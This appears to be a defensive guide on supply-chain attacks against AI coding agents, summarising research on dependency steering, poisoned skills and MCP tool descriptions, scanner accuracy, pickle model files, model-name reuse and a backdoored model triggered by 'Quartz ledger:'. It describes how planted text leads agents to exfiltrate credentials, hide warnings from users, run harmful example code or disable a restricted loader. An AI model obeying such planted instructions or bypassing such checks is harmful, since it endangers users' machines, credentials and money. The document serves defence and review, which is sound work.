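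The effect varied widely between models. The skill the researchers had tuned on Qwen raised GPT-5's rate from 1.3% to 29.3%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's only from 16.4% to 17.7%.

Encouraging creativity had the largest effect, raising the large Qwen model's rate to 44.6% on its own. Asking the model to consider more possibilities raised it to 17.2%, and asking only for a thorough answer had almost no effect (3.6%). A team that writes its own skills can reasonably ask for completeness, but should avoid general encouragement to be creative when the agent is selecting packages.

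These skills sounded harmless compared with an order to install malware, but some of their wording was unnatural or pushy. When Hsu and colleagues rewrote them to look fully ordinary, the large Qwen model's rate rose only to 8.3%. The highest rates therefore came from skills that were less well disguised.

The attack also makes the invented names more predictable. Of the invented names, 73.7% were unique with the normal skill and 54.4% with the modified one. An attacker would have fewer names to register, but still could not choose them in advance. An approved list blocks all such names, whatever the skill contains.

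### Choosing a version and a source

An agent can choose the right package but install an old version with a known vulnerability, a flaw that attackers can exploit. It may choose that version because it was current when the model's training data was collected.

*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested four models on more than 439,000 programming questions. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1. All four are now old, and none worked as an agent.

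| Problem in the generated code | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Web library version with a known vulnerability | 4.6% to 7.0% |
| Link to a missing file or service on a working site | 13.3% to 23.3% |
| Package marked as deprecated (no longer maintained) | 2.6% to 4.7% |
| Web domain that is dead or does not exist | 1.7% to 3.4% |
| GitHub Actions plugin that could not be found | 70.3% to 96.0% |

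A dead link is dangerous if its domain has expired, because anyone can buy the domain and serve malicious code from the old address. If the domain still has an owner, an outsider cannot put a file at the missing address, and the program only breaks. Packages that their owners have deleted carry a similar risk. Li and Gao found that the owner can sometimes publish different code under the same name.

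The last row covers plugins that GitHub runs when it automatically builds or tests a project. Many of the missing plugins were attributed to accounts that did not exist. Depending on the model, an attacker could have registered 15% to 35% of the accounts named for the missing plugins.

Agents specify versions more often than chat models do. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added, while earlier research found versions in about 9% of library-related chats. But a specified version may still be vulnerable. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* found that 2.46% of the versions agents chose in real pull requests had a publicly known vulnerability, compared with 1.64% for humans. A patched version existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

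The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix. They required a major upgrade in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for humans, and major upgrades often require changes to the project's own code. But the vulnerabilities in humans' choices were more often critical, and the two groups may have worked on different tasks, so these numbers do not show that agents are worse at the same job.

A setup file can also specify which version of a package an agent installs, or from which source. In July 2026 Bagmar and Saraf asked agents to set up projects whose files contained planted problems. They tested nine combinations of a model and an agent program, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI. None of the nine refused to install a version with a known vulnerability in any of 30 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code mentioned the vulnerability in 28 of its 30 runs, but only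 after installing the package.

The models could find these vulnerabilities when told to look. In a small test with one package, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the vulnerable version in two of ten runs without special instructions and in all ten when told to check versions. Telling Codex models to check names and sources did not help them catch vulnerable versions, but it raised their detection of a hidden package source from 0% to as much as 93%.

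Most agents also accepted an untrusted package source if the project's files named it. The same model could behave differently in different programs. Opus rejected an untrusted source on the local machine in ten of ten runs in Claude Code, but in nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected an untrusted external source in none of ten runs in Claude Code, but in all ten in Copilot CLI. A team therefore needs to test the exact combination of model and program it plans to use, and retest it when either changes.

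### Letting the agent propose and someone else approve

The agent that wants a package should not be able to approve it. If a skill has steered the agent, asking the same agent to reconsider gives the attacker's text a second chance to work. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. The agent proposes a package, an exact version and a source, and explains what the package is for.
2. A separate program works out every dependency and gathers information about each one.
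3. A person or a fixed policy approves or rejects the full set.
4. An account that the agent cannot use adds the approved packages to the internal registry.

The main burden is the reviewer's time. At the rate Twist and Zhang found, 1,000 pull requests would lead to about 13 reviews, or a little over four hours of work at 20 minutes each. A Python team might face about 28 reviews, since the rate for Python was 2.8%. Installs for quick jobs would add to these totals.

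Reviewing new packages should work better than asking about every command, since people approve nearly all routine prompts. This is a guess, because none of the steering experiments tested a separate approval step.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute Opus's better result in Claude Code to the program's pause for approval before each command. That explanation is plausible, but the two programs also give the model different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pause.

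### Giving the reviewer independent evidence

A reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation and the package's README sees the same persuasive text that may have misled the agent. The review should start with facts from other sources, such as the publisher's history, the package's age, known vulnerabilities and whether a trusted project links to it.

The reviewer also needs to see the dependencies. In PromptMink, `@solana-launchpad/sdk` looked harmless, but its dependency `@validate-sdk/v2` was malicious. Reading every dependency would take too long, so the program can highlight the ones that are new to the organisation, recently published or little used. A dependency added in a later version of an approved package also needs review, because the PromptMink attackers repeatedly changed the dependencies of packages that already had users.

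ReversingLabs connected its malware database to Google's Gemini CLI, and the agent then advised against `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. This shows that outside information can help, but it was a single demonstration by the company that sells the database, using a package it had already identified. Such a database does not cover malware that nobody has found yet, and if only the model receives the warning, the agent can still install the package.

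A program can block an install automatically when the evidence is clear. Bagmar and Saraf built a check that verifies names, sources and versions before installation, and they report that it closes most of the gaps they found. Such a check needs current vulnerability data and a list of permitted sources. It will sometimes block an old version that a project needs, so someone has to be able to grant an exception, with a reason and an end date.

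Teams can also test an agent's judgement before they rely on it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* proposes tasks in which the agent should reuse a package the project already has, avoid adding a new one, or choose a safe version. Some tasks state the organisation's rules and others leave them out, to test separately whether the agent follows rules and whether it chooses sensibly without them. The benchmark is only a design so far, but a team can write a few similar tasks from its past pull requests.

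### Recording what led to the choice

When an agent installs a bad package, the team needs to know whether the agent remembered the package, found it in a search or got it from a skill. Otherwise, the team may remove the package but leave the text that recommended it in place.

The program around the model can save the search results, web pages, READMEs, rule files and skills that the agent read before it first named the package. It should store the exact text with its source and the time the agent read it, because a web page or skill may change later. It should also record who approved the package.

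This record has to stay outside the model's memory of the session. Agents often shorten long sessions by summarising them, and *Compaction Laundering* describes how this can erase information about where text came from. An attacker can put a forged approval in a package's README, and the agent may later treat it as genuine. The text can even come from a dependency of a dependency. An approval should therefore count only if it appears in the approval system, whatever the agent's summary contains.

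Logs take up storage and need careful handling because they may contain private code or passwords. They also show only what the agent read, which may not have caused its choice. To find the cause, a team can repeat the task several times in an isolated environment, with and without the suspected skill or page. If the package appears in eight of ten runs with the skill and none without it, the skill is the likely cause. Liu et al. and Hsu et al. used similar comparisons to measure their attacks, but neither group tested the method as a routine defence.

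## Vetting skills and tools before an agent loads them

Reviewers have to check all the text that comes with a skill or an MCP tool, as well as its code, because the agent may treat any of that text as an instruction. Scanners can automate part of this review, but in tests published in 2026, the scanners that caught nearly every malicious skill also flagged many harmless ones, and those that raised few false alarms missed most attacks.

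### What the reviewer has to read

A code review should cover every script in the folder, not only the installer. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of ClawHub by the security company Koi, describes two skills that searched a prediction market as advertised. One line in the middle of the search function also let the attacker run commands on the user's machine.

A skill's written instructions often matter more than its code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills and labelled 632 harmful elements in them. SKILL.md contained 84.2% of these elements, and the scripts contained 8.5%. The harmful elements include commands to run a remote script, wording that discourages the agent from warning the user, and instructions in comments or invisible characters.

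A skill can also change the agent's own settings. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill whose setup script added a hook to Claude Code's settings file. Every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

A malicious skill can consist of files that each look harmless when read alone. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a troubleshooting skill. Its SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file copies the user's cloud credentials into the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a remote server. A reviewer has to follow the data from file to file to see the theft.

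A skill can also direct the agent to content outside its folder. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a skill on ClawHub called `money-radar` that offered advice on banks and brokerages. It required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the agent's advice at any time without changing the skill. A reviewer should therefore list every outside address that a skill uses and, where possible, have the content copied into the approved version.

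### Poisoned tool descriptions

When an agent connects to an MCP server, it asks for a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and arguments, often with a short explanation of each argument. The program around the model passes this text to the model, which uses it to choose a tool. A hostile description therefore reaches the model as soon as the agent connects, even if the agent never calls the tool.

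Suppose a server offers a currency converter whose description tells the model to first read a configuration file and put the contents in an argument called `notes`. A model that obeys will read the file with the agent's own file tool and send any passwords in it to the server. The description could also tell the model to add a recipient to every email it sends with a different tool, and that attack works even if the converter never runs.

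*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists tool metadata among the known ways to attack agents that use MCP. These attacks are hard for users to notice because a program may show them only the tool's name or a short summary, and the tool's description can contain invisible characters.

A reviewer can check a server by requesting its tool list and reading the raw reply, including the text for each argument, with invisible characters made visible. A description should explain only what the tool does and how to call it. A sentence about other tools, unrelated files or hiding something from the user is a reason to reject the server. Getting the list from a local server requires running its program, so the reviewer should do this on an isolated machine that holds no real credentials.

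### Example code that agents copy and run

An attacker can also poison a skill without giving the agent explicit instructions. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid harmful steps in the example code and configuration templates of skills. Coding agents tend to treat such examples as the recommended way to do a task, so they may copy the code into their own program and run it.

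The researchers generated 1,070 poisoned skills with a system they call PoisonedSkills and tried all of them on eight combinations of agent and model.

| Agent and model | Ran the harmful code | Wrote it but did not run it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 11.1% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 7.2% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 11.2% |
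| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 6.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 1.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 9.8% |

The table's rates for Codex and for OpenHands with MiniMax are too low because 61% and 64.5% of their runs, respectively, ended in technical errors. Among the runs that finished, Codex ran the harmful code 9.8% of the time, and OpenHands with MiniMax did so 71.8% of the time.

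Undisguised instructions to run the same kind of code never worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, so the 2.3% there is due entirely to the disguise. The agent program also makes a difference. GLM-4.7 ran harmful code about eleven times as often in OpenHands, which relies on the model to refuse such code, as in Claude Code, which adds its own checks.

Only one of the 1,070 examples was run by all three models in Claude Code, a nine-line script that added a second package source to pip's settings. The script looks like ordinary setup work, but it lets an attacker supply packages for later installs. Reviewers should therefore check any example that changes where software comes from.

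Static analysis, which inspects files without running them, caught 90.7% of the poisoned skills, while 2.5% got past both static analysis and the models' own refusals. The experiment began with the poisoned skill already loaded, so it measured what happens when a review fails or nobody does one.

### ClawHub from February to June 2026

In early February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

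Attackers presented the ClawHavoc skills as useful tools, such as wallet trackers, video summarizers and automatic updaters. Each skill had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners cannot open. Mac users had to paste in a command that installed Atomic Stealer, malware that takes saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi also counted 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool.

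VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, had analysed at least 3,016 skills when it published *From Automation to Infection* on 2 February 2026. It reported that hundreds showed malicious traits, although some of these were just badly written. One account had published 314 skills, all malicious. No antivirus engine flagged the example that VirusTotal examined closely, because the skill contained almost no code, but VirusTotal's language-model reviewer, Code Insight, detected the dangerous setup steps.

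Later that month, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the skill is new, Code Insight analyses the whole bundle. ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight classifies as benign and flags those it classifies as suspicious. One error by a language model can therefore put a skill on the registry without any person having read it. The maintainers cautioned that scanning is "not a silver bullet", according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*.

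By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. Some of the new malicious skills were disguised as security scanners.

Unit 42 then studied ClawHub from February to May. It found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked, even though the registry now used VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan. Two installed password-stealing malware on Macs. A third carried the Atomic Stealer command in a file padded to 22 megabytes, too large for many scanners to process. The last two were `money-radar` and a cryptocurrency scheme.

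Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so these five skills can't be used to calculate the scanners' failure rate. Two of the cases are still hard to excuse. The Mac skills, published in May, used nearly the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign, and ClawHub's automated audit gave one of them a "Pass". The security company JFrog had publicly described the padded skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

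OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

### Why estimates of malicious skills differ

Published estimates differ widely. In early February 2026 the security company Bitdefender put the share at about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed, according to Unit 42. The estimates from the three studies in the table range from about one skill in eight to one in 600.

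| Count | Where | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, March 2026 | Seven registries, including ClawHub | 400 of 150,108 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | Two other registries | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

Most of the gap comes from a single campaign, ClawHavoc. Without its 335 skills, Koi's count falls to 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%, close to the other two estimates. Similarly, one actor who imitated well-known brands published 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found. Without that actor, the malicious share in their study falls to about 0.07%.

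The studies also sampled different places. Koi looked only at ClawHub, during an attack. Liu and colleagues collected skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index public code repositories, and did not include ClawHub. Wang and colleagues covered both kinds of registry and confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from ClawHub (0.61%), compared with about 0.13% elsewhere. Their ClawHub sample came partly from an archive of old versions, so some of the 230 may no longer have been available.

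The counts also depend on definitions. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved when they ran it and two reviewers agreed that the abuse was deliberate. Of the 98,380 skills, 4,287 matched a suspicious pattern, 762 of those did something suspicious in the test environment, and the reviewers judged the abuse deliberate in 157. Wang and colleagues' detector flagged 620 skills, and their reviewers confirmed 400 of them by examining each one.

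The figure of 157 is a lower bound. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that sample is typical, they missed about 78 attacks among the candidates alone. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that did not fire during the 60-second test, and it is unclear how many of those would have done harm. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

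An attempt to repeat the study also suggests an undercount. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and the published detection program detected six of those when they reran it. Some attackers' servers may have gone offline by then, which would make a malicious skill look harmless in a test.

Audits of the same registry can produce different results. *ClawdPwned* reports 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556 on ClawHub, a seventh of Koi's count from a sample of similar size. None of the five malicious skills named in *ClawdPwned* is on Koi's list, so at least one of the audits probably missed skills that the other would have counted.

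Some widely quoted numbers count skills with security flaws, not malicious skills. According to TechInformed, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 ClawHub skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed credentials. A careless author can cause such a flaw. Guo and colleagues report that Snyk confirmed malicious payloads in only 76 cases.

### One pattern from a few accounts

For MalSkillBench, Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Of these, 81% came from two accounts and 86.3% used a fake prerequisite like ClawHavoc's. Identical copies inflate such totals. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious ClawHub skills, but only 100 remained after they removed exact duplicates.

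Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals or overriding its other instructions. Attackers may rarely use this method because fake prerequisites work well enough, or the public reports that Guo and colleagues used to find samples may have missed such attacks.

A scanner that recognises the fake prerequisite will score very well on real samples, even if it misses other attacks. Guo and colleagues therefore generated malicious skills to cover other attacks and added the 3,214 that passed a test run in an isolated environment. Together with the real samples and 27 from existing scanners' test suites, these made 3,944 malicious skills. They compared them with 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as harmless.

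### How well scanners detect malicious skills

Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The table shows seven of the twelve scanner configurations that Guo and colleagues tested.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Precision | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 |
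| Cisco Skill Scanner, model mode | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Static rules | 84.0% | 56.6% | 2,542 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static mode | Static rules | 35.6% | 78.5% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Static rules | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 |

Static rules match known patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. They are fast and easy to audit, but they miss many attacks written in ordinary prose. In static mode, Cisco's scanner caught 46.9% of the attacks in code and 18.7% of those in written instructions.

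Antivirus engines are good at recognising known malware. On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rose to 87.9%. It caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. The test favoured VirusTotal, which had probably analysed many of the same files during the February campaign. Its very low number of false alarms may also overstate its accuracy, since the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

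Language-model reviewers can compare what a skill does with what it is supposed to do. Reading a password file may be normal for a backup tool but not for a weather report. Wang and colleagues' detector, MalSkills, depends on this kind of judgement. In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, it caught 92% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Without its language-model reasoning step, it flagged 49% of the harmless ones.

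A scanner's accuracy also depends on the model it uses. Wang and colleagues obtained those results with GPT-5.3-Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, recall fell to 70% and false alarms rose to 14%. An organisation that changes the model behind its scanner should therefore retest it.

Small models can vet skills locally, which helps when a skill contains private code. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first extracts suspicious behaviour with ordinary programs, then uses a small model to judge whether the skill's purpose explains it. On MalSkillBench, SkillLite reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905, compared with 0.886 for Sentry's full mode, and took about 27 seconds per skill. Its score fell to 0.807 on a separate set of confirmed malicious skills from public registries.

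Detectors trained on labelled skills have trouble with unfamiliar sources. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that caught 95.6% of malicious skills from unfamiliar attack families and flagged 3.3% of harmless skills. On skills from collections absent from its training data, it caught 97.3% of the malicious ones but also flagged 36.0% of the harmless ones. In one of these collections, paired skills differed only in their commands. The harmless version displayed free disk space and the malicious version deleted files, but the model flagged both every time.

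When Huang and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.5 for a verdict, it flagged none of the harmless skills in those pairs. But it flagged skills sparingly in general. It caught 72.1% of malicious skills in the first test and 42.8% in the second, with false-positive rates below 1% in both.

The remaining method is to run the skill in isolation and observe its behavior. Liu and colleagues put each candidate in a container with fake passwords and keys, ran it several times and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. If a fake key leaves the container, that is hard-to-dispute evidence of a leak. But a skill can be harmless until it runs on a certain date, for a certain user or where a certain file is present, and an instruction that only biases the agent's answers leaves no trace in the system calls.

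It is hard to say how much isolation adds. Liu and colleagues' program caught only nine of 100 malicious skills on Wang and colleagues' test, but it filters skills with static rules first, so many attacks may never have reached the isolated run.

Attackers can exploit the gaps in each method by moving harmful content outside the files a scanner reads, rewording or encoding it, delaying it, or writing text that misleads a language-model reviewer. A scanner should therefore report any file it skipped or could not open, and the organisation should treat that result as a failure.

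All these tests used skills, so they do not show how well scanners detect poisoned tool descriptions.

### How many alerts are real

The precision figures in the scanner table assume that about half of all skills are malicious. On a public registry, far fewer are, so a much smaller share of alerts is real. For M malicious and H harmless skills, the share is:

real share of alerts = (recall × M) ÷ (recall × M + false-positive rate × H)

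The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that the scanner flags. Liu and colleagues' registries held 157 confirmed malicious skills and 98,223 others. If all the others were harmless, MalSkills would catch 92% of the malicious skills (144) and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones (4,911). Only about one in 35 of its alerts (2.9%) would be correct.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Real share of alerts |
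|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 92% | 5% | 144 | 4,911 | 2.9% |
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 154 | about 23,000 | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 136 | about 15,200 | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 34 | 98 | 26% |

An alert from MalSkills is much more likely to be correct during an outbreak, when more skills are malicious. In early February, Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. At that rate, about 71% of the scanner's alerts would have been correct.

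When Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills, 400 of its 620 alerts (65%) were real. The other 220 were false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.15%, far below the 5% in their test. Chance alone does not explain the difference, since 5 false alarms among 100 skills are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. The harmless skills in the test were popular ones from ClawHub, and popular skills may do more things that look risky than the average skill does. With a false-positive rate of 0.15%, about half of the alerts in the 98,380-skill example would be real. Anyone buying a scanner should therefore measure its false alarms on the kinds of skills their own agents use.

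A registry could hardly have people review 23,000 false alarms, but the same scanner would produce only about five for a team that wants to approve 20 skills. That team should choose high recall and accept the extra reading.

### A review procedure

A team can review a skill or MCP server in six steps:

1. Before opening the component, write down what its task should require, including files, network addresses and commands. Decide whether the agent needs the component at all.
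2. Download the exact version under its full identifier and record its hash. List every file, and reject the component if it contains an archive that nobody can open.
3. Run a high-recall scanner that uses a language model, and check any programs with an antivirus service. Use the alerts to decide what to read first.
4. Read the instructions, scripts, settings and example code, and follow sensitive data from file to file. For an MCP server, read the raw tool list too. Treat every prerequisite as a separate component that needs its own approval.
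5. Run the component on several ordinary tasks in an isolated environment with fake credentials. Compare what it does with the list from step 1.
6. Add that exact copy to the internal catalogue, and review each new version before agents can load it.

The scanner in step 3 should preferably use a model from a different company than the agent's model. In Qu and colleagues' experiment with Claude Code, between 13% and 21% of the poisoned skills got past any one of the three models, but only 1.6% got past all three. The models were doing tasks rather than reviewing skills, so this is indirect evidence that a second model would help.

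Step 4 takes the most time, but a reviewer can often stop early by rejecting any skill that tells the user to paste in a command from a web page or install a program from an unknown account. That rule alone would have excluded most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected.

### What a passed scan does not show

A skill that passes a scan may be only slightly less likely to be malicious than an unscanned one. In the 98,380-skill example, one skill in 627 is malicious before any scan. That falls to about one in 800 among skills that pass VirusTotal, and to about one in 7,400 among those that pass MalSkills.

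Even these odds apply only to an average skill. An attacker can test a skill against public scanners and revise it until they no longer flag it, as Dependency Steering did with two scanners.

A scan also covers only the files it is given, not the packages the skill installs, the pages it fetches or the other skills the agent uses with it. Wang and colleagues cite work in *MaliciousSkillBench* showing that several skills can carry out a harmful task together even when scanners that inspect each one separately find nothing wrong.

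Passing a vetting check also does not show that a skill serves the user's interests. In the cryptocurrency scheme that Unit 42 found on ClawHub, a skill instructed agents to pool their users' money in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could then buy a new token at its lowest price before allocating any to the agents. The skill did not need to install malware because the agents would send the money themselves.

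## Loading model files from public hubs

A downloaded model can do harm in two ways. Its file may contain code that runs when a program opens it, or its weights (the numbers it learned in training) may make it misbehave. Microsoft treats the first as ordinary malware and calls the second model poisoning. Safer file formats largely solve the first problem, but poisoned weights have no comparable fix.

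### Why opening a model file can run code

PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has traditionally saved them with pickle. A pickle file does not contain a finished object. It contains instructions for building one, and Python carries them out in order as it reads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* and Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe how an attacker can abuse this:

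1. An instruction imports a function by name. Harmless models use this to rebuild their own parts, but the name can refer to any Python function on the computer, including one that runs system commands.
2. The next instructions supply the function's arguments, such as the text of a command.
3. An instruction called REDUCE calls the function with those arguments.
4. Python continues through the file and builds the model, which may then work normally.

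A pickle file can call existing functions but can't define new ones. This hardly limits an attacker, because the file can call Python's built-in `exec` function, which runs any Python program it receives as text.

A safetensors file contains only data, with no instructions for the loader to run. It starts with a table that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, which the loader only has to copy into memory. GGUF, a common format for models that run on personal computers, also restricts a file to data.

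Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The most popular of these files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists joblib, dill, ONNX and HDF5 among the other formats that can carry code. It is therefore safer to allow only formats that store data and no code than to block files whose names end in `.pkl`.

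PyTorch has also made pickle files safer to open. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its `torch.load` function has used a restricted loader by default. According to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, this loader calls only functions on a short approved list. Older versions lack this default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that let a saved training file run code on PyTorch versions before 2.6.

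Restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, another restricted loader, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. An agent that gets such an error may turn the restriction off, because that only requires setting one argument.

### Code that comes with the weights

Using a model's weights requires a program that combines them correctly. Transformers includes such programs for most common types of model. For a new type, the publisher may put Python files in the model's repository, and setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets Transformers download and run them. Loading a model with this option can therefore run an attacker's code even if all the weights are stored in safetensors.

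Checkmarx, a software security company, advises reviewing this extra code even when the weights are in a safe format. The code can often be avoided, because Transformers eventually adds its own support for many models. Its developers have also removed remote code from the built-in version of LightGlue, an image-matching model, according to release notes collected by depscope.dev. If a model's instructions tell the agent to set `trust_remote_code`, someone should first check whether a current version of Transformers can load the model without it.

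### What file scanners catch

Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, did not flag the two reverse-shell models that ReversingLabs found in early 2025. PyTorch normally packs model files as ZIP archives, but the attackers used 7z, which probably kept Picklescan from reading them. The 7z format also kept `torch.load` from opening the files, so a victim would have had to unpack them another way. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the technique rather than a finished attack.

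The pickle data inside was also broken just after the malicious instructions. ReversingLabs built similar files to test the effect. Picklescan reported an error and missed the dangerous function, but Python ran the code before reaching the damaged part. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever a repository changes and also shows results from outside companies such as JFrog. If a file has no result, its scan may be pending or may have failed. The warnings appear on the website, so an agent that downloads a model through a library may never see them. The program that runs the agent should request the scan result and treat a missing one as a failure.

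The labels are not very informative. Qin and colleagues found a valid result for 8,859 pickle files, of which 5,840 had the label "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They count all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. They also ran Picklescan on those 21 files and another 685 pickle files that had no valid result, and it wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 (25%). JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some malicious models on Hugging Face are not marked as dangerous.

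Most scanners look for the names of suspicious functions, which harmless models sometimes use too. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, instead steps through the file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then checks whether the file uses each function to rebuild a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms on the 9,544 pickle files in their survey. The researchers assembled the test themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered, so other malicious files may be harder to catch.

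A team that accepts only safetensors files and refuses remote code avoids most of this uncertainty. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and give agents only the converted copy.

### When somebody else takes over a trusted name

Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's account name and the model's name, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. In 2025 Unit 42 showed that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old identifier. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

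When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, requests for its model fail until an attacker recreates the account and the model. These failures can warn users. But if the publisher transfers the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, and users see no failure. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the same name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model without interruption.

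Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service, the researchers found models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They then registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. Both services deployed the replacement, which gave the researchers access to the machine running it. On Vertex AI they reached a container with limited access, while on Azure they gained an initial foothold in the customer's cloud environment.

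Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed vulnerable models. Unit 42 found reusable model names in thousands of open-source projects, including in documentation, example notebooks and default settings, where an agent is likely to look for a model.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose publishers no longer exist and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. Unit 42 did not describe a similar change by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and it warned that the risk remained for anyone who loads models by name alone.

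### Why a commit hash prevents the swap

The program can avoid the problem by requesting an exact commit as well as a name. In Transformers, the `revision` argument does this. Without it, the library fetches the newest version.

A commit's hash depends on the repository's files and history. An attacker who recreates the account and reuses the model's name and every file name still cannot make different files produce the old hash. A request for that hash will fail unless the attacker uploads an exact copy of the original commit, which is no more dangerous than the original.

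The commit hash has to come from the version that somebody reviewed. If an agent looks up the current hash just before loading the model, it may pin the attacker's version. A branch name such as `main` gives no protection, because the repository's owner can point it at new files. Remote code may also come from a second repository, which has to be pinned separately with the `code_revision` argument in Transformers.

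A pinned model stops loading if it is deleted from the hub, so a team should keep its own copy of any model it depends on. As with package lockfiles, a matching hash proves only that the files are the expected ones.

### Weights with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that a model shows only when its input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees that the capital is Quito.

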